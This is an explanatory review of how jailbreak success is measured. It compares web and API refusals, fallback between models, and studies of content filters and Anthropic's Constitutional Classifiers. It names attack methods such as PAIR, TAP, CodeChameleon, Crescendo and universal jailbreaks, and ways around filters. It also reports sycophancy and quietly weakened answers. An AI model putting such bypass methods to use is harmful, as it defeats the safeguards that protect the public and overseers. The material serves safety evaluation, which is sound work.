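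A model's filters can change while its name stays the same. After a report from Amazon described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also changed the biology filter on 6 August 2026. The model was called Fable 5 throughout. A researcher who records only the model name and the month could combine results from before and after such a change without noticing.

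### What happens after a block

The web product and the API differ most clearly after a filter blocks a request to Fable 5 or 5.1. By default, the web product reruns the request on a less capable Opus model, currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If users turn fallback off, the conversation pauses instead. When a filter blocks a request to Opus 5 or 5.5, the request goes to Opus 4.8 with the same kind of notice.

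On the API, a developer has to set up the fallback. Otherwise the program receives a refusal and no second answer.

This can make the web product easier to bypass than a default API call, even with identical filters. In an example with invented figures, the filter blocks 80 of 100 disallowed requests and Fable gives disallowed content for 5 of the other 20, so the API's bypass rate is 5%. On the web, Opus gets the 80 blocked requests, and if its own safeguards fail on 4 of them, the web product's bypass rate is 9%. Opus may give less useful answers, as the design intends, so a strict judge might not count all 4 as bypasses, though a keyword judge would.

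Fallback also complicates attacks that run over several turns. If a developer has switched it on, then for about an hour after a fallback model takes over a conversation, the API sends later turns directly to that model. A tester who does not check the model named in each response could attribute Opus's answers to Fable. In a streamed reply, where the text arrives as the model writes it, a block can come partway through. The fallback model then continues from the partial text, so a single answer can contain text from two models. With streaming off, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model starts over.

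Anthropic also charges for some blocked API requests, to discourage attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. The charge applies when its filters for biology, reasoning extraction or competing AI models block a request before any output, but not when its cyber filters do. An attack of 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), tried 50 times on Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens, would cost only $2.50. The blocked tries also count against the account's rate limit, which is probably the greater nuisance.

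All of this assumes that the safeguards are visible. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave weaker answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, but users saw no sign of it in the conversation. *AI safety controls become transparent*, published by it-daily, reports that the company apologised after criticism and made the web product switch openly to Opus 4.8 instead. A keyword judge would record a deliberately weakened answer as a successful attack. A judge that scores usefulness might detect that something was missing, but it could not distinguish a safeguard from an ordinary bad answer.

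### What "API access" can mean

A paper that reports testing a model "through the API" leaves several possibilities open.

The simplest API setup is a default call, sent without a system prompt. For Anthropic's recent models, the filters still run, and a blocked request gets no answer. An older or smaller model from the same company may have fewer filters on the same API, so the filtering on a default call depends on the model.

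Many real applications add a system prompt, tools and perhaps a fallback. A customer-service bot whose instructions limit it to questions about deliveries might refuse most disallowed requests because they are off-topic. Another developer's prompt might make the model more willing to answer by telling it that its users are security professionals. Neither result can be assumed to hold for claude.ai, where Anthropic writes the system prompt.

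Developers can also buy the same model from a cloud company, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When Anthropic updated its biology filter in August, the change reached the Claude apps and Anthropic's own developer platform first, with the cloud versions to follow. For a time, the same model could have had different bypass rates depending on the seller. A cloud company could also add its own filters, which would lower the rate further for its customers.

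Fallback also depends on the seller. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes testing software called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect can use Anthropic's automatic fallback only through Anthropic's own API, and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services it gives a warning and ignores the setting. The same test script could therefore record an answer from Opus through one seller and a refusal through another. Anthropic has since added the feature to a version of its API that it runs itself for Google Cloud customers.

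### One model with two sets of safeguards

Approved customers can sometimes get the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and the company offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted access programmes.

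The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. The two cost the same, and which safeguards apply depends on the customer's verified status, not on the underlying model or the price. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports, however, that Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

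So knowing the underlying model isn't enough for a refusal profile. An ASR for attack-software requests could be accurate for Mythos and still be far too high for Fable. A rate measured on Fable could be too low for a verified customer, though Anthropic may permit that customer some content it disallows for the public, and an answer with permitted content isn't a bypass.

The rate at which filters block requests is not a measure of the bypass rate. Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions are presumably harmless, so the figure would be about the same whether the filters caught nearly every disallowed request or only half of them. In early testing across claude.ai and two of Anthropic's other products, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40%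 fewer for biology. Either fewer false alarms or more missed attacks could explain the drop. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Checking this would require running the same set of requests, already labelled by people as disallowed or harmless, against both versions.

Comparing Fable with Mythos would also be an unusually clean way to measure how much safeguards reduce jailbreak success. A tester with access to both could send them the same jailbreaks, with the same system prompt and judge and with fallback off, and attribute most of any difference in success to the safeguards. Only a verified organisation could run the test, and it would need Anthropic's permission to attempt bypasses. Mythos has its own safeguards, so the difference would understate the gap between Fable and the underlying model without safeguards.

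## Do web products and APIs answer the same requests differently?

Researchers can usually reach a model through both its web product and its API, so they can send the same text by each route and compare the answers. Several groups have done this since October 2025. They found differences in most comparisons, but the web product was sometimes more cautious than the API and sometimes less. None of them tried jailbreaks, so their results don't show how far an attack success rate (ASR) measured through an API differs from the bypass rate of the matching web product.

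The results still matter for a refusal profile. An attack success rate measured through an API would be an upper limit for the web product if the web product were the same model plus extra safeguards. The web answer should then be the more cautious one nearly every time the two differ.

### A hundred sensitive statements

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, came closest to directly testing whether web products and APIs answer the same requests differently. They wrote 100 statements, 20 in each of five categories: religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and a mixed group that includes violence, drugs and crime. During one week in October 2025, they gave every statement to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, once through the API and once through the web page. They tried to automate the web pages but failed, so they entered those prompts by hand,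 each in a new conversation.

For each pair, judges decided which answer was more moderated. The judges were GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and two of the researchers, who worked together.

| Product | Judge | Web more moderated | API more moderated | No difference | Sign test *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Humans | 6 | 4 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 73 | 0.12 |
| Gemini | Claude Haiku | 42 | 6 | 52 | below 0.001 |
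| ChatGPT | Humans | 3 | 1 | 96 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 18 | 13 | 69 | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT | Claude Haiku | 78 | 5 | 17 | below 0.001 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that web interfaces consistently moderate more than APIs, and all six rows lean that way. The last column is not in the paper. It gives the *p*-value from an exact sign test on the published counts. If neither route were stricter, each pair with a difference would be equally likely to go either way, and *p* is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For example, 27 such pairs would split 18 to 9 or more unevenly about 12% of the time.

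Four of the six rows are therefore compatible with no difference between the routes, but because the study is small, they are also compatible with a real one. If the web answer were stricter in two thirds of the pairs that differ, a study would need almost 70 differing pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this. At the rate of differing pairs GPT-4o found for Gemini, that means about 250 statements. Agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three judges read the same answers.

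Chance can't explain Claude Haiku's verdicts, so the case for a consistent gap depends mainly on what that judge was responding to. It agreed poorly with the humans. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 on the Gemini pairs and 0.04 on the ChatGPT pairs. On ChatGPT, where Claude Haiku found the 78 to 5 split, it agreed with the humans on only 14% of the pairs. GPT-4o did little better overall, with kappas of 0.18 and 0.15.

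The instructions to the judge models may explain part of this. Under these instructions, an answer counts as more moderated if it refuses or changes the subject, but also if it gives much less detail or adds more warnings. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on the web and 1,389 through the API, so the web answers had more room for warnings. The instructions also label each answer and have the judge reply with one of the labels. If those labels named the interface, they showed the judge models where each answer came from.

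A fourth judge avoids the labelling problem because it saw one answer at a time. It was a classifier that Lipphardt and colleagues had trained in earlier work to mark answers as moderated or unmoderated. It marked 82% of the web answers and 58% of the API answers as moderated, but that gap comes entirely from ChatGPT, where the figures were 86% and 26%. For Gemini, they were 78% on the web and 89% through the API, the reverse of the pattern they claimed. By the human verdicts, the share of moderated answers was only two percentage points higher on the web for each product.

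The researchers also placed one sentence differently on the two routes. They told the model that it was an expert at responding to statements, using a system prompt through the API but typing the sentence before the statement on the web. On the web, it was therefore part of the user's message and presumably came after the provider's own instructions. This placement could explain some of the difference between the routes. The researchers also included no harmless statements for comparison, so a general difference in style between the two routes would look the same as a difference in moderation.

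The definition of "moderated" is the bigger limitation for predicting a bypass rate, because an answer that delivers disallowed content with three warnings counts as more moderated than one without them, even though both are bypasses. Many of the statements, such as one asking what happened in Tiananmen Square, were not disallowed requests, though another asks how to kill the leader of a country.

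At least for Gemini, the API was more often the stricter route on the subjects closest to those in jailbreak papers. By GPT-4o's verdicts, it was stricter by about three to one in the mixed group that included violence, drugs and crime. The web was stricter by seven to one on sexuality and two to one on politics, and the two routes were even on hate speech. These ratios are weak evidence because they come from only 27 differing pairs across five subjects, but they don't support treating an API bypass rate as an upper limit on the web rate for violent or criminal requests.

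The Gemini API also blocked every attempt to use Gemini as a fifth judge, returning safety as the reason, so API access is evidently not always unguarded.

### Refused on one route, answered on the other

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, recorded a much clearer difference, though for a single prompt. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups and migration from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web, saying that a score would lend the claim credibility. Through the API, the model of the same name scored it 25 in all 20 runs.

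The API runs used a temperature of zero, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so the 20 scores provide little more evidence than one would. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation for the web product refusing 15 times in a row when the API never refused. Estimating the web product's refusal rate for this prompt from the API results would have given 0%, but the true rate was close to 100%.

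OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused the same prompt through the API in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February 2026. Scarso and colleagues report no refusals from any OpenAI model on the web, but their February comparison of web and API leaves this model out. The Claude result supports the idea that web products are stricter than APIs, but the OpenAI result is a reason to doubt that this holds generally.

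Neither pattern lasted. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the claim through the API without refusing, as did Opus 4.6 on the web, and GPT-5.1 Chat's successor never refused in 20 API runs. The request was also for an opinion about a bad argument, which providers do not normally prohibit, so the results are better evidence of how differently two routes can treat one borderline prompt than of how either treats a request for malware.

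Web scores could also be higher or lower than API scores. In February, Gemini 3 Pro gave the claim an average of 15 through the API and 36 on the web. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave it 75 through the API and mostly 0 on the web, although its two averages had been within about three points of each other in November.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared refusals over more prompts, using 401 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. They sent each question to ChatGPT's web page and to the matching API model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search on and off, three times in each condition. They collected all 4,812 responses within one week.

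In the study, prompts refused in one setting were often answered in another. Accuracy differed by only two or three percentage points between the web products and the APIs, so comparing average scores would have missed most of these differences. Similarly, a refusal profile can get the overall refusal rate about right even though the product refuses different requests from the ones the profile assumes.

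Turning on web search also affected accuracy, lowering it by up to eight points and changing which route did better on one of the two benchmarks.

Repeating every prompt also helps separate differences between the web and the API from variation between runs. Up to 21% of the prompts got inconsistent answers over three runs of the same condition, so two answers from the same web page can differ about as visibly as one from the web and one from the API. Encarnación and colleagues accounted for this by checking whether answers from different routes disagreed more often than answers from the same route.

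Lipphardt and colleagues collected one answer per statement and route, so they could not measure how much answers vary at random within a route. Such variation shouldn't favour either route, so it can't explain a split like 78 to 5. But it adds differing pairs in both directions, which makes a real difference between the routes harder to detect.

### Seven systems on ordinary benchmarks

In the largest comparison, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6 points. They ran every question five times by each route and waited until all browser and API sessions were ready before sending it, so that every system received it within seconds of each other. This makes it unlikely that an update between the two measurements caused the gap.

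All seven systems scored 1.9 to 4.6 points lower on the web than through the API. Switching between the two could matter about as much as changing the model version, since GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API.

The direction of the difference was less consistent on individual benchmarks. The web product did better in seven of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. Two of these seven differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, both for GPT-5.3 Instant. One was on BBQ, where the model scored 93.9% on the web and 91.5% through the API.

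Encarnación and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark as Wang and colleagues and, with search off, found the web product slightly less accurate than the API. They used ChatGPT without logging in, while Wang and colleagues used Enterprise accounts, and the two groups drew different samples of questions. Either difference, or chance, could explain why the results differ. The direction of a small gap measured on one kind of account may not hold for another.

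The study provides very little evidence about refusals of any kind. Its accuracy figures exclude refusals, and 99.9% of all responses yielded a usable answer. Its table would have been the same even if the web product had refused disallowed requests twice as often as the API.

The most relevant benchmark is probably the one on sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with whoever is asking. It uses 100 pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum found the writer of each original post not at fault. The other post in the pair is a rewrite that reverses the roles, so the writer is in the wrong. A model that sides with the writer both times counts as sycophantic on that pair.

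The seven systems avoided sycophancy on an average of 79% of the pairs through the API and 67% on the web. Six of the seven were more sycophantic on the web. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the most, from 73% through the API to 44% on the web.

If a product that agrees with its users more readily also complies with them more readily, the web's bypass rate would be higher. That is a guess, since sycophancy about a family quarrel and compliance with a disallowed request are different behaviours that a provider can train separately. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires on the web and through the API. The API versions scored lower on hostility, which is also surprising because one might have expected stricter safety settings on the web.

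Answers were also less repeatable on the web. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time on the web. Nobody has tested whether responses to disallowed requests also vary more on the web. If they do, people who retry would occasionally get an answer to a request that the web product normally refuses.

Wang and colleagues' rank correlations averaged 0.52 but ranged from 0.07 on a school maths test to 0.96 on two other tests. On one of those two, a test of expert knowledge, API scores ran from 14% to 63%, so small shifts could not reorder the systems. The success rates of different jailbreaks on one model are often spread at least as widely, as in Fang and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.1. A ranking of attacks might therefore hold up better in the web product than a ranking of similar products. This is an inference from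 how rankings behave in general, and a safeguard that completely blocks one class of attack would still change the order.

The paper's main text says that every question went into a new chat, but an appendix says that the 200 BBQ questions ran one after another in a single chat. The researchers repeated that test on two systems with a new chat for each question, and accuracy hardly changed. Sharing a chat probably makes no difference for multiple-choice questions, but it could for jailbreaks, since an earlier refusal may affect the next answer.

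### Adding the system prompt to the API call

One way to make the API behave like the web product is to give it the same system prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this for five systems, using publicly circulating versions of the providers' prompts, which may be incomplete or out of date.

The change did not close the accuracy gap. The average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points, a difference well within the margin of error. The individual gaps listed in the appendix average 3.8 points before the change and 4.2 after, so the published averages seem to come from a different calculation, but neither set of figures shows an improvement. After the change, 22 of the 45 combinations of system and benchmark still differed significantly from the web.

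The prompts did make the API's answers less repeatable, with 95.4% agreement between runs, so the remaining difference from the web was no longer significant. They also changed some systems' sycophancy results a lot. The table gives the share of pairs on which each system avoided siding with the writer both times.

| System | API | API with approximate system prompt | Web product |
|---|---|---|---|
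| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

The prompt brought the API within about two points of the web product for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so a test on that model alone would have suggested that the method worked. For Gemini, it overshot by 11 points. It moved the API further from the web product for Claude Opus and GPT-5.3 Instant, and had almost no effect for Claude Sonnet.

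Wrong or outdated prompt texts could explain these failures, as could other parts of the web product that the API doesn't reproduce, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Copying a published system prompt into an API call changes a jailbreak test somewhat, but may not make it closer to the web product. Testers can find out only by running at least some of the same requests on the web.

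### Long conversations

All these studies used single questions, but some jailbreaks build up over many turns. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the web product and the API over longer exchanges. They studied how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of mania or are drifting into conspiracy theories, and didn't test for disallowed content either.

Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, starting from 14 opening messages and continuing each conversation for 20 turns. The researchers ran all 14 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the chat interface and the API, for 56 conversations in total. For the chat interface, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. They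 rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3, and the totals below are averages per turn.

| Model and route | Harmful behaviours | Helpful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o, web | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5, API | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, web | 2.3 | 3.2 |

GPT-4o behaved considerably worse through the API than on the web. It scored about 40 times higher on the web for suggesting outside help, but it did this so rarely through the API that the ratio is not very informative. GPT-5, in contrast, did slightly better through the API. The evidence for this reversal is weak for harmful behaviours, where the difference is less than half its standard error, and somewhat stronger for helpful ones. An estimate of the web–API gap based on GPT-4o would still have been wrong for GPT-5, because the large gap in harmful behaviours almost disappeared.

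The GPT-4o gap also shrank as the conversations went on. At first, the API version reinforced delusions and escalated far more than the web version, but the two were level after about 15 turns. The web version's extra caution seems to have worn off. If safeguards against disallowed requests fade in the same way, a comparison based on opening messages would overstate how well the web product resists attacks spread over many turns. With only 14 conversations per condition and moderate agreement between the graders, these results support little more than testing long conversations separately.

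Kirgis and colleagues took more care than most to match the models. They used special API endpoints, separate from the ones most developers used, that OpenAI described as pointing to the versions then in use in ChatGPT. Lipphardt and colleagues name their API model only as GPT-5. If they used the ordinary developer endpoint, their ChatGPT web and API answers came from different models, which could explain why the web answers were twice as long.

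Even when a study uses the right endpoint, its results can depend on how requests reach it. Kirgis and colleagues reached OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Scarso and colleagues also started with OpenRouter but stopped using it because its scores differed by up to 10 points from those they got directly from the providers. Some of the apparent web–API gap in the delusion study could therefore come from the intermediary. Jailbreaks may be at least as sensitive to such details, since attacks tuned to one API wrapper often fail on another, according to a finding from November 2026.

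Kirgis and colleagues found the largest change for GPT-5 between two dates on the same route. An earlier benchmark had run the same 14 openings through the same API endpoint in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's release, and harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. By early October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by roughly as much, although the endpoint's name had not changed and the same judge model graded both sets. A researcher who tested the API in August and the web product in October would have seen a very large difference between the routes, almost all of it due to the time between the tests.

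## How much do safety filters lower the success of published attacks?

Experiments that run the same attacks on a model with and without safety filters show how much the filters reduce jailbreak success. Comparisons of web products with APIs can't show this, because ordinary questions rarely trigger a filter. In the experiments, the reductions are mostly large, but their size depends on the attack, the filter and how many harmless requests the filter's owner is willing to block.

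### Three checks

Most jailbreak studies test only the model and may therefore overestimate how well attacks work in practice, according to Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They write the complete pipeline as

Filter(LLM(Filter(*P*))).

The inner filter checks the prompt and either passes it to the model or blocks it. The outer filter checks the model's answer. An attack succeeds only if neither filter flags anything and a GPT-4 judge classifies the final output as serving the harmful goal.

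The researchers took 417 distinct harmful requests from five existing test sets, covering ten categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm. They paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, for example a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. They ran ten attack methods on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, though not every method on every model. They tested six filters separately: OpenAI's moderation service, LlamaGuard, PromptGuard, InjecGuard, GradSafe, and OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used as a filter.

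For each combination they report four rates, all as shares of the harmful requests:

- The ASR is the share that the judge counts as successes with no filter in place.
- The input detection rate is the share of prompts that the filter flags.
- The output detection rate is the share of answers that the filter flags.
- The pass rate is the share of requests for which the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer.

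The pass rate doesn't include the judge's verdict on whether the answer is harmful, so a request counts as a pass even if the model refuses, as long as the filter flags neither the prompt nor the refusal. The main tables therefore don't give the share of requests that pass the filter and also produce a harmful answer, which is the rate that matters for a product.

### Why the two rates can't be multiplied

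On the open model Mistral-7B with OpenAI's filter, PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, had an ASR of 94% and a pass rate of 18%. CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a programming task, had an ASR of 42% and a pass rate of 64%. The paper compares the two rates directly by marking a pass rate red when it exceeds the ASR. That comparison would suggest that the filter raised CodeChameleon's success by 22 points, which is impossible for a filter that only blocks content.

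Multiplying the rates looks more sensible, but it assumes that the filter is equally likely to flag successes and failures. Without that assumption, the two rates only set limits. With PAIR, 6% of requests failed even without a filter. At most 6 of the 18 points that passed can be failures, so at least 12% of requests both succeeded and passed, and at most 18% did. With CodeChameleon, 58% of requests failed, and these could make up most of the 64% that passed. Joint success could be anywhere from 6% to 42%. In general,

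max(0, ASR + pass rate − 1) ≤ joint success ≤ min(ASR, pass rate).

An appendix to the paper charts how many successful and failed attacks each filter detected, which gives the joint rate directly. The table compares these counts with the limits for four attacks on Mistral-7B.

| Attack and filter | ASR without filter | Pass rate | Possible joint success | Product of the two rates | Joint success counted |
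|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Attack, OpenAI | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP, OpenAI | 98% | 28% | 26–28% | 27% | 27% |
| PAIR, OpenAI | 94% | 18% | 12–18% | 17% | No usable count |
| CodeChameleon, OpenAI | 42% | 64% | 6–42% | 27% | 13% |
| CodeChameleon, LlamaGuard | 42% | 20% | 0–20% | 8% | 1% |

The chart for PAIR implies an ASR of 72% instead of 94%, so its joint count doesn't belong with the other figures.

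Multiplying the success rate without a filter by the share of attempts that passed OpenAI's filter gives 27% for both TAP and CodeChameleon. That is right for TAP, because nearly every attempt succeeded without a filter, so almost all that passed were successes. For CodeChameleon, the true figure is about 13%, because the filter flagged 69% of successes (29 of every 42) but only 12% of failures (7 of every 58). A failed attack often produces a refusal or a useless answer, which leaves little for an output filter to flag. Most of the CodeChameleon attempts that passed were therefore failures, and with LlamaGuard, 19 of every 20 were.

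A team that corrects a refusal profile by multiplying each published ASR by a filter's pass rate would make the same mistake. The result would usually overstate the bypass rate, and by more for attacks that often fail. It could understate the rate if the disguise that gets a request past the model also hides it from the filter. To avoid this, the team needs the filter's detection rate on successful attacks or the results for each request.

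Filters can also change which attacks work best. Adaptive Attack had the highest ASR of the four without a filter but never succeeded with OpenAI's filter. Despite its name, it adapts to the model, not the filter. It also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words, which a chat page does not show.

TAP also revises its prompts, and in the main tests it had no information about the filter. When Xin and colleagues let it use the filter's verdicts, its success rate on Mistral-7B rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The reductions in this section are mostly for attacks whose designers had not planned for the filter.

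### GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo

The results for OpenAI's own models are closer to what people use, but the paper's published rates leave wide ranges of possible values. The table applies the same limits to these results.

| Model and attack | ASR in the main test | Possible joint success, OpenAI filter | Possible joint success, LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, PAIR | 54% | 4–50% | 2–48% |
| GPT-4o, TAP | 41% | 0–35% | 0–28% |
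| GPT-4o, CodeChameleon | 71% | 12–41% | 0–13% |
| GPT-4o, ReNeLLM | 76% | 15–39% | 0–3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, TAP | 66% | 4–38% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CodeChameleon | 54% | 1–47% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ReNeLLM | 90% | 22–32% | Inconsistent figures |

Filters clearly reduced the success of ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it inside another task, on both models. On GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 76% to at most 39% with OpenAI's filter and at most 3% with LlamaGuard. The figures for PAIR on GPT-4o are consistent with the filter stopping almost every successful attack or almost none. If the pattern from CodeChameleon on Mistral-7B holds here, the true success rates are probably in the lower part of each range.

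Some rows in the paper's results for these models can't be correct. For PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI filter flagged 57% of prompts, so at most 43% of requests could have passed, but the paper reports 50%. The row for Adaptive Attack on GPT-4o repeats several figures from the ReNeLLM row, which looks like a copying error. These mistakes don't undermine the overall finding that filters stop many attacks, but they are a reason not to copy single cells into a profile.

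Filters detected Crescendo, which builds up to a request over several turns, almost entirely at the input stage, even though the attack's early turns are designed to look harmless. On GPT-4o, Crescendo succeeded on 43% of requests, but OpenAI's filter flagged only 10% of the outputs and LlamaGuard 11%. These rates don't support the explanation Xin and colleagues give for their report that filters detect Crescendo well, which is that the final harmful output remains detectable.

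Those input detection rates are also almost the same as the filters' rates on plain harmful requests with no jailbreak at all:

| Filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Crescendo inputs flagged, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 76% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 46% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 97% |
| o3 | 99% | 98% |

One explanation is that the researchers gave the filters the original request instead of the conversation. If so, the low pass rates for Crescendo are weak evidence of how well the filters block multi-turn attacks. An input filter given only the harmless-looking turns might flag none of them, and at least 32% of requests would then still succeed after LlamaGuard's output check (43% minus 11%).

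The baseline is also less reliable for the two OpenAI models than for the open ones. Researchers who run an open model themselves know that no filter is present, but they can't be sure of that when they query a company's API. The "unfiltered" rates for GPT-4o may therefore already include some filtering by OpenAI.

### The price in false alarms

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter. This is true, but it makes the filters look better than they are, because it relies on the best filter for each attack, chosen after the results were known. PromptGuard, one of the six filters, flagged every harmless request as well as every harmful one, so its near-zero pass rates don't show that it can tell them apart.

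The other filters flagged between 5% (OpenAI's service) and 14% (o3) of the harmless requests, with LlamaGuard at 6%. OpenAI's service also missed 23% of harmful requests that used no jailbreak. A chart of apparently the same test shows OpenAI's service flagging 2% of harmless requests and LlamaGuard 10%, so the ranking of the better filters is uncertain. All these false-positive rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, where few people ask about topics such as the history of bombs.

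Speed also limits which filters a chat service would use. In the paper's table, o3 took 7.22 seconds and cost about one US cent per sample, while LlamaGuard took 0.028 seconds. (The text gives the same numbers in milliseconds, apparently by mistake.) The provider of a free chat product probably doesn't run o3 as a filter, so o3's near-perfect detection is probably a poor guide to that product's bypass rate.

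### Anthropic's classifiers

A provider can test the filters it plans to use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples from it to train the classifiers. One classifier checks the user's input. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

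The best-known result for Constitutional Classifiers comes from an automated test on chemical weapons. The safety-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, about a 20-fold reduction. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, describes the test as 10,000 synthetic prompts, but the full paper reports these rates for 5,681 held-out attempts, which used methods missing from the classifiers' training data.

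The 86% is high partly because the researchers discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a "helpful-only" model, one trained to be helpful but not given safety training. This makes sense for testing a filter, since a prompt that fails even without the filter can't show whether the filter works, but it makes 86% a poor starting rate for a profile.

A second comparison used a random tenth of the queries people wrote while trying to break an earlier prototype. The judge counted an answer as harmful if it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

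| Defences in place | ASR on sampled red-team queries |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The starting rate of 14% is far lower than 86%, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get past the safeguards. The classifiers still reduced it by a similar factor, 28, to 0.5%. Safety training alone lowered the rate by only two percentage points. For this subject, a paper that tests a model without its filters therefore measures safety training, the weaker of the two defences.

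Part of that reduction came from a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any product. The improved version, which produced the 4.4% figure, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, which was not statistically significant. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions.

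Some attackers who keep trying also succeed even when the success rate per query is low. In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited people to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question. An attacker facing the real product would have a harder time, because the participants got feedback from an automatic grader and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

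A classifier's protection also depends on the software around it. During the earlier test of the prototype, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this leak, which counts toward the product's bypass rate.

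### The successor system

The first classifiers read the input and the output separately, as in Xin and colleagues' formula. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two kinds of attack that exploit this separation. One scatters a request through a longer text, and the other has the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless on its own. Both tend to make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined these techniques lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, so even an answer that gets through may be less useful.

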